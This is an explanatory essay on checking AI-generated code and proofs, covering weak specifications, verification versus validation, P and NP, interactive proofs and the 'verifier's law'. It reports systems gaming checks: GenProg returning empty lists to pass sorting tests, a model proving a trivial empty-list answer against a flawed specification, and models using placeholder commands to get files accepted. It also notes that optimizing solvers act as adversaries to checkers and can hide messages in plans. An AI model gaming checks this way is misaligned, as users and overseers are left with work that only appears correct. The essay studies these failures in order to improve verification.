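# Checking AI-generated solutions against what was asked for

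## What has to be checked, and against what

AI systems can now write computer programs, mathematical proofs and research that no person has read in full. Checking these solutions means finding out whether they are correct and whether they solve the problem the user had in mind. The subject draws on software testing, formal verification (using mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves) and the part of computer science that compares how hard it is to check an answer with how hard it is to find one. Most of the difficulties appear even in very small examples.

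Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and it returns some code. The person's *intent* is what they wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. A *specification* is a written statement of what counts as a solution, which could be the request itself, a few example lists with their correct outputs, or a set of formulas. The *solution* is the code. The *checker* is the person, program or AI system that accepts or rejects it. The same terms apply in mathematics, where the specification is the statement of a theorem, the solution is the proof, and the checker has usually been a referee.

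Before relying on the code, the person needs an answer to three questions:

- Does the specification capture the intent?
- Does the solution meet the specification?
- Can the checker be believed?

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, code can meet its specification and still be useless if the specification describes the wrong behavior.

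### The sorting program

An obvious specification for a sorting program is "the output is in order", meaning that no item comes before a smaller one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no items to be out of order.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, recounts how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program. GenProg repairs faulty programs by making random changes and keeping the ones that pass more tests. The researchers' tests measured whether the output numbers were in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list every time. The tests worked as designed, but they checked less than the researchers wanted.

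The repair is to add a condition: the output must contain exactly the input's items, each as many times as it occurs in the input. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) puts the two conditions together in a formal definition, under which a function $f$ is a sorting algorithm if

$$\forall l,\ \mathrm{permutation}(f(l),\, l) \land \mathrm{IsSorted}(f(l)).$$

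For every list $l$, $f$ must return a permutation of $l$ in increasing order. Without the permutation condition, a program that always returns the empty list would qualify, and without the ordering condition, so would one that returns its input unchanged. A permutation also keeps duplicates, so [2, 5] is not a correct output for [5, 2, 2, 5], even though it is in order and contains the same distinct values.

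The specification for sorting is about as well understood as any, and *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a language for programming by specification, calls sorting the canonical example. But the specification still leaves out a good deal. It doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible ordering of the list until it finds one that is in order satisfies it. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the program could run for 77 years. The specification doesn't limit memory either, so a program that uses all of the machine's memory could also satisfy it.

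A sort may also need to be stable, which means that it keeps tied items in their original order. Suppose a list of customers' orders is already arranged by date, and the user wants it sorted by customer name. A stable sort keeps each customer's orders in date order, but an unstable one may shuffle them and still meet the definition. In *Djinnlang*, the implementer has to prove that the comparison is a total order to show that sorting a list has only one possible result. In a total order, any two items can be compared and two different items never tie. Whole numbers meet this condition, but orders compared by customer name don't, because two orders from the same customer tie. The user may then care which of the permitted results comes back.

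Even a requirement as simple as "the list is sorted" has to be made more precise. Wayne points out in *why dont people use formal methods* that it doesn't specify what is being sorted or by what criterion. For example, if house numbers are stored as text, "10" will come before "9" unless the sort compares them as numbers.

One could add all of this to the specification, and probably should for a database that serves millions of people, but a user with twelve numbers doesn't need to. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats it as normal for a formal specification to leave out some of what the user intended, in which case many different programs may satisfy it. Whether the gap does any harm depends on which of those programs the AI system produces.

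### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether something meets its specification, from *validation*, checking whether the specification was the right one. GenProg's program that returned empty lists passed verification, at least on the tests it was run against, but any user would have failed it on validation.

Verification compares one written thing with another, so a machine can do much of it. Validation compares a written thing with what a person wants, for which the machine has no independent standard. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. The article's example is a request to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4],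 with a single copy of each number, while another wants [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. The request fits both, so checking code against it can't show which program the user wanted.

A *formal specification* is written in a language with exact rules, so that a machine can decide whether a proof establishes it. The exact rules remove that ambiguity, but the specification can still contain mistakes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met them. One specification, for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, required an item to be in the output exactly when it was in the input *and occurred once in the output*.

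The empty list also satisfies this condition. No item belongs to an empty output, and no item occurs once in it, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every item. The model returned the empty list, with a valid proof that it met the specification. Any orderly selection from the input without repeats would also have passed, such as [2] for the input [5, 3, 5, 2].

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful outputs by hand and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from prose. The sample was small, with five outputs for each combination of language and data source. It also included only tasks that a model had completed, and tasks with weak specifications are easier to complete, so the share of flawed specifications overall could well be lower. Still, these were short, self-contained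 problems of a kind that programmers have written down many times before.

Expert reviewers do not reliably notice when a specification is too weak. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which required that every element of the result appear in both inputs and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. An automated method found this gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

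A specification can also be weak because its writer derived it from the structure of the code instead of the meaning of the problem. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) gives an example, a formal claim about a program that sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. The claim is that the output has as many elements as the input, which is true, but a program that did no sorting could also satisfy it. Calling the code "formally verified" would be accurate but misleading. Keles, a blogger on programming languages and verification, makes the general point that having a perfect prover does not mean having good theorems about your system.

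### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong solution, and *complete* if it accepts every right solution when given suitable evidence. A solution is right if it meets the specification, so a sound checker may still accept an unwanted answer, such as an empty list, if the specification allows it.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve without the other. A checker that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts a wrong solution, and one that accepts everything is complete, because it never rejects a correct one. Real checkers fall between these extremes. For example, running a sorting program on ten short lists is not a sound check, because a program that fails only on lists longer than a thousand items will pass.

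The clause about evidence is there because some checkers need more than the solution. A proof assistant (software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof written by a person or an AI system) will not accept a correct sorting program without a proof that it is correct. Bursuc and colleagues found that models produced implementations easily but had more trouble with the proofs, so some attempts their pipeline counted as failures may have contained working code.

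Less obviously, a checker can be incomplete because it fails to recognize that two specifications are equivalent. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) looks at automatic methods for comparing a newly written specification with a trusted one. In one case, the trusted version required a permutation of the input with duplicates removed, in nondecreasing order. The new version required no duplicates, strictly increasing order and the same members as the input. Both describe the same list, but the automatic search found no proof that they were equivalent, and they scored only 0.171 out of 1 on a measure of shared logical vocabulary. Neither result shows that the new specification was wrong.

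For most purposes unsoundness is the more dangerous defect, since it lets a wrong solution through with a certificate of approval, whereas incompleteness wastes good work. (Lahiri uses the same two words for specifications, and there they run the other way: a sound specification never rejects a valid program, and a complete one rejects the invalid ones.)

### Four kinds of checker

In practice the sorting program will meet one or more of four checkers. An AI system that reviews the code counts as a reader.

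| Checker | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A known answer | The solution gives the right result on a question that somebody has already settled | Whether the method behind the result was right, or works on any other question |
| A test suite | The program behaves as expected on every input in the suite | How the program behaves on inputs that nobody tried |
| A reader | The solution makes sense and, if the reader knows the intent, serves it | That no error slipped past the reader |
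| A proof assistant | The solution meets a formal specification on all possible inputs | That the formal specification matches the intent |

A known answer seems the most modest of these, and open research problems don't have one, but it can catch errors that a much broader check misses. As Lahiri notes, even the expected output for a single test input is a small piece of specification. The file in which the model "proved" its sort-and-deduplicate program also contained, in a comment, one worked example with the output [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. The proof covered every possible input and still missed the problem, but the empty list fails this example, which somebody had worked out from what the function was for.

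Of the four, a proof assistant gives the strongest assurance that a solution meets the specification, but that assurance depends on the checker itself being correct. People usually trust the checker because only a small part of it has to be right. In his slides *Machine-Checked Proofs and the Rise of Formal Methods in Mathematics*, de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, says that "a small trustworthy program can check formal proofs", and adds that anyone who distrusts Lean's own checker can export a proof to a different one.

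What surrounds that small program has to be checked too. The languages in the vericoding benchmark have commands, meant for unfinished work, that make the verifier assume a falsehood or accept a placeholder instead of a proof. Bursuc and colleagues ran a script to catch models that used these commands to get a file accepted, and barred the models from altering the specifications.

### Why the question became pressing

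These distinctions are not new, but in 2025 and 2026 more code arrived without a human having thought the problem through. Lahiri recalls that the coding tools of 2021 mostly suggested lines to a developer, who looked at each suggestion before accepting it. Newer tools, known as agents, write, test and debug whole features, and some users practise "vibe coding", describing what they want and accepting the result with little or no review.

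Agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest host of program code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, stated in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's own code that September. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus does not define a "contribution", and the number comes from internal records that no outside party has verified.

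Human attention has not grown nearly as fast. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report, and 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code or other output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*.

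## The view that checking a solution is easier than finding it

Many computer scientists think that checking an AI system's work usually takes much less effort than redoing it, because people can recognize a right answer far more quickly than they can find one. Reviewers could not keep up if they had to redo the work to check it.

In Sudoku, for example, the solver has to fill a grid so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and may try and abandon many combinations on the way. Someone checking the finished grid only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains all nine digits and that the original clues are unchanged, and doesn't need to know how the solver filled it in.

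Factors are also easier to check than to find. Someone factoring 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn will succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the length of the number. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

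Cook also concludes that an unreliable AI system can still be useful where checking an answer is far easier than generating one, because the user can throw away the bad answers and ask again.

How well a checker filters a model's attempts depends on its soundness, meaning how reliably it rejects wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the user will on average receive one right answer and about two wrong ones (99 × 0.02 = 1.98). Most of the answers the checker accepts are therefore wrong, even though it judges about 98% of the attempts correctly.

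### P, NP and certificates

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of tasks by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n². In complexity theory, polynomial time counts as fast and anything beyond it as slow. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

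*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm answers correctly in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a fast checker can confirm. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

$$x \text{ has the answer yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x, w) \text{ accept}.$$

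The evidence w is a *certificate*, extra information that makes checking quick. The formula makes V complete, meaning that every "yes" instance has a certificate that V accepts, and sound, meaning that no certificate can make V accept a "no" instance.

For Sudoku, with grids of any size so that the problem can grow, the question is whether a partly filled grid has a valid completion, and the certificate is the completed grid. For factoring, the question is whether a number has a factor between 2 and some limit, and the certificate is the factor. The question of whether a formal statement has a proof of at most n symbols is also in NP if one measures time against n, and the certificate is the proof.

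Other certificates are less obvious. One could show that 97 is prime by trying all the possible divisors, but this takes too long for large numbers. Cook points out that primes have certificates as well. One kind is the Pratt certificate, which for 97 consists of the number 5 and the prime factors of 96, which are 2 and 3. The checker divides three powers of 5 by 97 and finds that 5<sup>96</sup> leaves a remainder of 1, 5<sup>48</sup> leaves 96 and 5<sup>32</sup> leaves 35. Since only the first leaves 1, the powers of 5 go through 96 different remainders before they repeat, which is possible only if 97 is prime. For a large prime, the factors in the certificate need certificates of their own, but all of them together are still short.

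A certificate can even show that no better solution exists. Suppose x + 2y and 2x + y can each be at most 6, and someone claims that the largest possible value of x + y is 4, reached when x and y are both 2. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, so x + y can't be more than 4. Many optimization problems have certificates of this kind, and Cook remarks that a phone could then verify a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

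Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems that no algorithm can always solve quickly. Completing large Sudoku grids would be one such problem, because a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding proofs of limited length would be another.

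Even if P ≠ NP, a problem whose solutions are quick to check may also be quick to solve. Factoring, for example, might have a fast algorithm that nobody has found. There is a shortcut for 8,051, which equals 90² − 7², or 83 × 97. The conjecture is also about the worst cases as inputs grow without limit, so ordinary cases may be easy, as newspaper Sudokus are for a computer. It would not give people a quick way to check a "no" answer either. Cook says it is usually harder to certify that a problem has no solution, because it is difficult to know whether one has looked hard enough.

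The view that checking a solution is easier than finding it doesn't depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Even if P equals NP, checking might still take much less computation in practice, because an algorithm that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use.

### How a weak checker can test a stronger solver

An NP certificate is a single message. In an *interactive proof*, the checker can also ask randomly chosen questions and accept a small chance of error. The solver, or *prover*, may have unlimited computing power and may send anything. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, shows how a checker can still catch a false claim.

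The prover claims that the values of f(x, y) = x + xy add up to 3 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. This is true, since the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The prover and verifier both calculate modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count.

1. The prover sends 3X, which is the sum over y with x left open: f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = X + 2X. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for X and gets 0 + 3 = 3, which agrees with the claim.
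2. The checker draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. Since 3 × 5 = 15, the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 15.
3. The prover sends 5 + 5Y, which is f(5, Y). The checker puts in 0 and 1 for Y and gets 5 + 10 = 15, as it should.
4. The checker draws a second number, say 7. The expression 5 + 5Y gives 40. The checker works out f(5, 7) = 5 + 35 = 40 for itself, and accepts.

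Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. It can't send 3X, because 3X gives a total of 3 and the checker would reject it. It has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 1 + 2X. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, and 1 + 2X agrees with 3X only at X = 1. If the checker draws 1, it won't catch the false claim.

If the checker draws 5, the false line gives 11 but the true sum is 15, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It might send the line 5 + Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. This new line agrees with the true line, 5 + 5Y, only at Y = 0. If the checker then draws 7, the new line gives 12 but f(5, 7) is 40, so the checker rejects.

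The prover can therefore succeed only if one of the two draws hits the single number where a false line meets the true one. Each draw does so with probability at most 1/101, so the total chance of error is at most

$$\frac{1}{101} + \frac{1}{101} = \frac{2}{101} \approx 2\%.$$

This bound holds however clever the prover is, as long as it can't predict the draws. A prover that knew in advance that 5 would be drawn could choose a false line that has the right value at that point.

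The protocol saves the checker no work with two variables, since the checker could have added the four numbers directly. With 100 variables, direct addition would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> values of f, while the protocol takes 100 rounds and one value of f. For n variables that each appear to at most the power d, the chance of accepting a wrong total is at most nd/p, where p is the prime used in place of 101. If n is 100 and d is 1, keeping 101 as the prime would give a useless bound of 100/101, but a 40-digit prime brings the bound below one in 10<sup>37</sup>. The prime also has to be larger than any possible total, or two different totals could leave the same remainder.

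Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker, and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player in a complicated board game can force a win within a set number of moves. A full winning strategy may be far too long to write down, but a strong enough prover can still convince a polynomial-time checker that one exists.

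The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), proved in the early 1990s, shows that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the certificate is. The rewritten form is somewhat longer and spreads the effects of an error throughout the text. A proper certificate for a true claim always passes, and if the claim is false, anything the prover writes fails at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

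Both theorems require an exactly stated claim. In the example, the checker could calculate f(5, 7) because f was a formula, but no such formula exists for "this code will be easy to maintain". An exact claim can also fail to capture what was asked for. For instance, the same protocols would confirm that GenProg's empty list was sorted. The theorems have still influenced AI safety research, including proposals for AI systems to debate in front of a human judge.

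### Judging everyday work

People judge most work without having an exact claim to check. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has argued that judging is generally easier than generating, including in fields that nobody has formalized. John Wentworth, who disagrees with him, suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano has a somewhat stronger intuition, that verifying solutions is generally "easy", not just easier than generating them.

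The argument for this view is that people often successfully judge work they couldn't have done themselves. A middling computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. A company that buys a graphics chip can run programs on it to see whether it performs as advertised, but very few companies could build one. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains the results of experiments took a lot of work, but inventing the theory was much harder.

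*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on an online forum, uses the problem of telling whether a program will ever stop as a counterexample. A commenter replies that most people's intuitions come from ordinary experience: reviewing papers is easier than writing them, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and it's easier for users to tell that software is useful to them than to write it. The commenter considers these observations relevant to AI because people make them in exactly the situations where they want to delegate work.

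In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, calls it a general principle that evaluating something is easier than doing it. He mentions sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level. His example of a bug report is closer to the mathematics, because the report is in effect a certificate. Finding a bug may mean searching a whole program, but if a colleague names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a programmer can go straight to that line and confirm it.

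People who delegate can also reject work they can't assess. A manager can send back a report that is too obscure to judge and ask for a clearer one, a buyer can turn down a machine if they can't tell whether it is safe, and a referee can reject a proof they can't follow. Checkers who do this will reject some good work, but they needn't accept more bad work. This is probably the best reply to counterexamples about solutions that nobody could check, because a person who wants work done usually needs only one acceptable solution.

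But the everyday evidence has weaknesses. The observation about fraud covers only the frauds that somebody caught. Managers, buyers and referees also rarely depend on a single inspection. A manager sees an employee's work over months, a buyer can return a faulty product, and other researchers may try to repeat a published experiment years after a referee approved it. Judging seems easy partly because of these later checks, which an AI system's user may not have time for.

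Checking can also be easier than solving and still take too much work. If reviewing a piece of code takes a tenth of the time it took to write by hand, a team that starts to receive a hundred times as much code will need ten times as many hours for review as it used to spend on writing. On Christiano's view as Wentworth describes it, checking takes little effort in itself, which is a stronger claim than the everyday comparisons support.

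### Verifier's law

In 2025 the view acquired a second part, about which tasks AI systems will learn. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a score for each attempt adjusts the model. Anyone who can check solutions to a task automatically can produce those scores. The "verifier's law" that Wei derives from this is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

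- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check corresponds closely to the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, has all five properties. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has made progress on problems like this. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

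The importance of low noise in a check is easy to underrate. If a check takes little compute, a system can try many solutions against it and has many chances to find any gap, as GenProg did.

Wei allows that checking is not always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. An essay may contain more claims than its reader has time to look up, and anyone can propose a diet of "only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

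One of Wei's examples of easy checking is less convincing. Engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but he says any layperson can quickly verify whether it works. A visitor can see that photographs load and messages arrive, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or would keep working during a sudden rush of users, and the company that runs it presumably cares about both.

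Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can quickly mark a competition problem in mathematics. With enough good tests, a computer can check a program that would be tedious for a person to read. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players would speed up the checking of answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list. Somebody also has to write the key or the tests, though they can reuse them for every solution they check afterwards.

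### What the view predicts, and the results of 2026

If Wei is right, AI systems should first master tasks whose checks are exact, repeatable and easy to run, such as competition mathematics, formal proof and programming with good tests. Tasks like designing a diet should come much later. Wei calls the result a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

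The mathematics of 2026 fits this view well. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the series of results from May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A month later it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out.

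Forecasters had expected much less. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

A computer could check several of these results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written its Navier–Stokes results in full in Lean, and that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem with Alpöge, also said he had Lean-verified proofs. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean.

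Finding the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took much longer than checking it. Alpöge says he worked with Claude for about six weeks (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). One checking program accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

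Those times somewhat understate the work of checking. The slower program ran on 80 processor threads and used about 37 hours of processor time, and two other checks were still running when Sutherland last updated the page that day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes a full verification that took about a day and involved dozens of people. The verification also benefited from earlier work, since Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Even so, a day is very short compared with the 167 years the problem had been open.

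The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have all five of Wei's properties. Mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof, and a sound checker adds almost no noise, but a check that takes minutes is slower than he asks for, and a proof with even one gap earns no partial credit. His confident forecast covered only problems with all five properties, so the result went beyond it. A plausible explanation is that models learn from many smaller problems with quick checks and can then apply the skill to larger ones. Wei allows for something similar when he notes that averaging right-or-wrong scores over many problems gives a graded score.

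Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend much beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would fit the law quite well, because guests disagree about what makes a wedding good, the result comes months after the planning, and nobody can repeat the same wedding many times to find the best seating plan.

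But this way of testing the law is biased. People can see that an AI system has mastered a task only if they can check its work, so successes at hard-to-check tasks are easy to miss. Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four of his properties, and that benchmarks without them would have difficulty becoming popular. AI companies may also have concentrated on mathematics and programming because progress there is easy to demonstrate, in which case some of those fields' lead comes from effort and money. A fairer test would include tasks that are slow and expensive to check, such as designing diets, where checking means following people for several years. AI companies would also need as much reason to work on those tasks as on mathematics and programming.

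## The view that checking can be as hard as solving

NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. People who think that checking is easier than solving often take their examples from this class, such as Sudoku and factoring. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that these examples therefore support only the claim that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim". Finding out whether checking is easier in general also requires looking at problems outside NP.

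### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops rather than running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and then stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

To see why, suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could use it to build a contrary program that takes the text of any program as input. The contrary program first runs the checker to find out whether that other program would halt if given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it halts. Now the programmer gives the contrary program its own text. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it halts. The checker is wrong either way, and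 the same construction works against any other checker.

Several commenters thought Wentworth's comparison was unfair because the person writing a program can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. Easy programs are also easy to check. For example, a program with no loops and no functions that call themselves, even indirectly, always halts, and a computer can quickly confirm that a program has neither. Someone who delegates work only has to judge the program they receive, and Turing's proof doesn't show that any particular program is hard to judge.

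One commenter adds that the customer can refuse unclear cases, and compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The builder can make a 12-inch pile. If the builder delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it would take very precise instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means for sand, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The customer can tell the programmer to try again without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

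However, even a single object can be harder to check than to make. Another commenter gives the example of a semiprime, the product of exactly two primes. Anyone with a computer can make a very large one by multiplying two large primes, but someone given only the product would probably have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime. The maker can remove this difficulty by also sending the two primes, which serve as a certificate. How hard a solution is to check therefore depends partly on whether the solver has a certificate and shares it.

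### Solvers that look for the checker's mistakes

Sending work back helps only if the checker notices that the work is unclear. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, another participant replies that an adversary would look for wrong solutions that the checker would accept without any doubts.

Checkers can be confident and wrong even when nobody is trying to fool them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method failed, which showed that the proof was flawed even though the theorem was true.

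Any process that produces many candidates and keeps the ones that pass a check can act as an adversary, even if nobody intends harm, because it will tend to find the check's weak points. GenProg did this with its empty lists, and an AI system that has learned from a checker's verdicts may do the same.

The commenter who suggested sending work back accepts that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody has found the flaw, other people can usually confirm it quickly. The commenter looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out.

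The other participant doubts that this is good evidence. If flaws were hard to confirm even after being pointed out, people would also have trouble recognizing counterexamples, so they would see few even if many existed. The same participant cites the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer has found a real flaw in the other's case. This is weak support because, as a third participant replies, jurors may not understand the court's criteria or may ignore them.

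The commenter's answer about software is more convincing. If Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. Researchers could also look for flaws that take people one hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how quickly the examples run out. But another commenter asks how this would ever show that a program is safe. Fixing one hole after another improves the program but doesn't establish that none are left.

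### One example and every case

One failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has no bugs requires ruling out failure on every possible input. Logicians call "there is an input on which this program fails" an existential claim and "this program works on every input" a universal claim. A single example can prove an existential claim, but it can't prove a universal claim about many cases. A single counterexample can refute a universal claim, as Heawood's map did.

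Suppose an AI system redesigns a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, and the engineers want to know whether the new circuit always gives the same results as the old one. A single pair of numbers for which the circuits give different sums would prove that they don't always agree, but proving by testing that they do would require trying every pair. There are 2<sup>64</sup> pairs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

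Deciding whether two circuits differ is a problem in NP, because a pair of numbers on which they differ is a short certificate. Deciding whether they are equivalent is in *co-NP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP are different. If so, some equivalent circuits have no short certificate of their equivalence. Adding circuits are regular enough to have a short proof of equivalence, but other circuits may not be.

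A commenter on Wentworth's post gives an example that is closer to the worries about AI. Someone can show that a plan contains a hidden message by decoding the message, but reading a plan is not an easy way to confirm that it contains none.

The halting problem has the same structure. "This program halts" means there is a step at which the program stops, and a record of the run up to that step is a certificate. "This program runs forever" means the program doesn't stop at any step, and some programs that run forever have no certificate of any length. If they all had one, a computer could run a program and search for its certificate at the same time. Either the program would stop or the search would succeed, so the computer could decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

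In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. In what is now called *Rice's theorem*, he proved that if a property depends only on a program's results, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property.

Sorting is one such property. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P and then correctly sorts its input list. The second program sorts lists if P halts, and otherwise never reaches the sorting step. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program sorts could therefore decide whether P halts.

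Rice's theorem rules out a single method for checking all programs, but a programmer who wants others to trust a sorting program can still write one whose correctness is easy to see. The theorem also has no bearing on how often an ordinary-looking program contains a trap, which depends on who wrote the program and how.

### Certificates of manageable length

Certificates can make universal claims easy to check too. One commenter on Wentworth's post observes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check a purported proof that it does. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even, without anyone having to try every pair.

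The solver still has to find such a proof, and the proof has to be short enough to check. Nobody can guarantee this in general. Suppose every program that halts had a certificate of halting no longer than some limit a computer could calculate from the program's length. The computer could then try every text up to that limit and decide whether the program halts. No computer can do this for every program, so some short programs that halt must have extremely long certificates.

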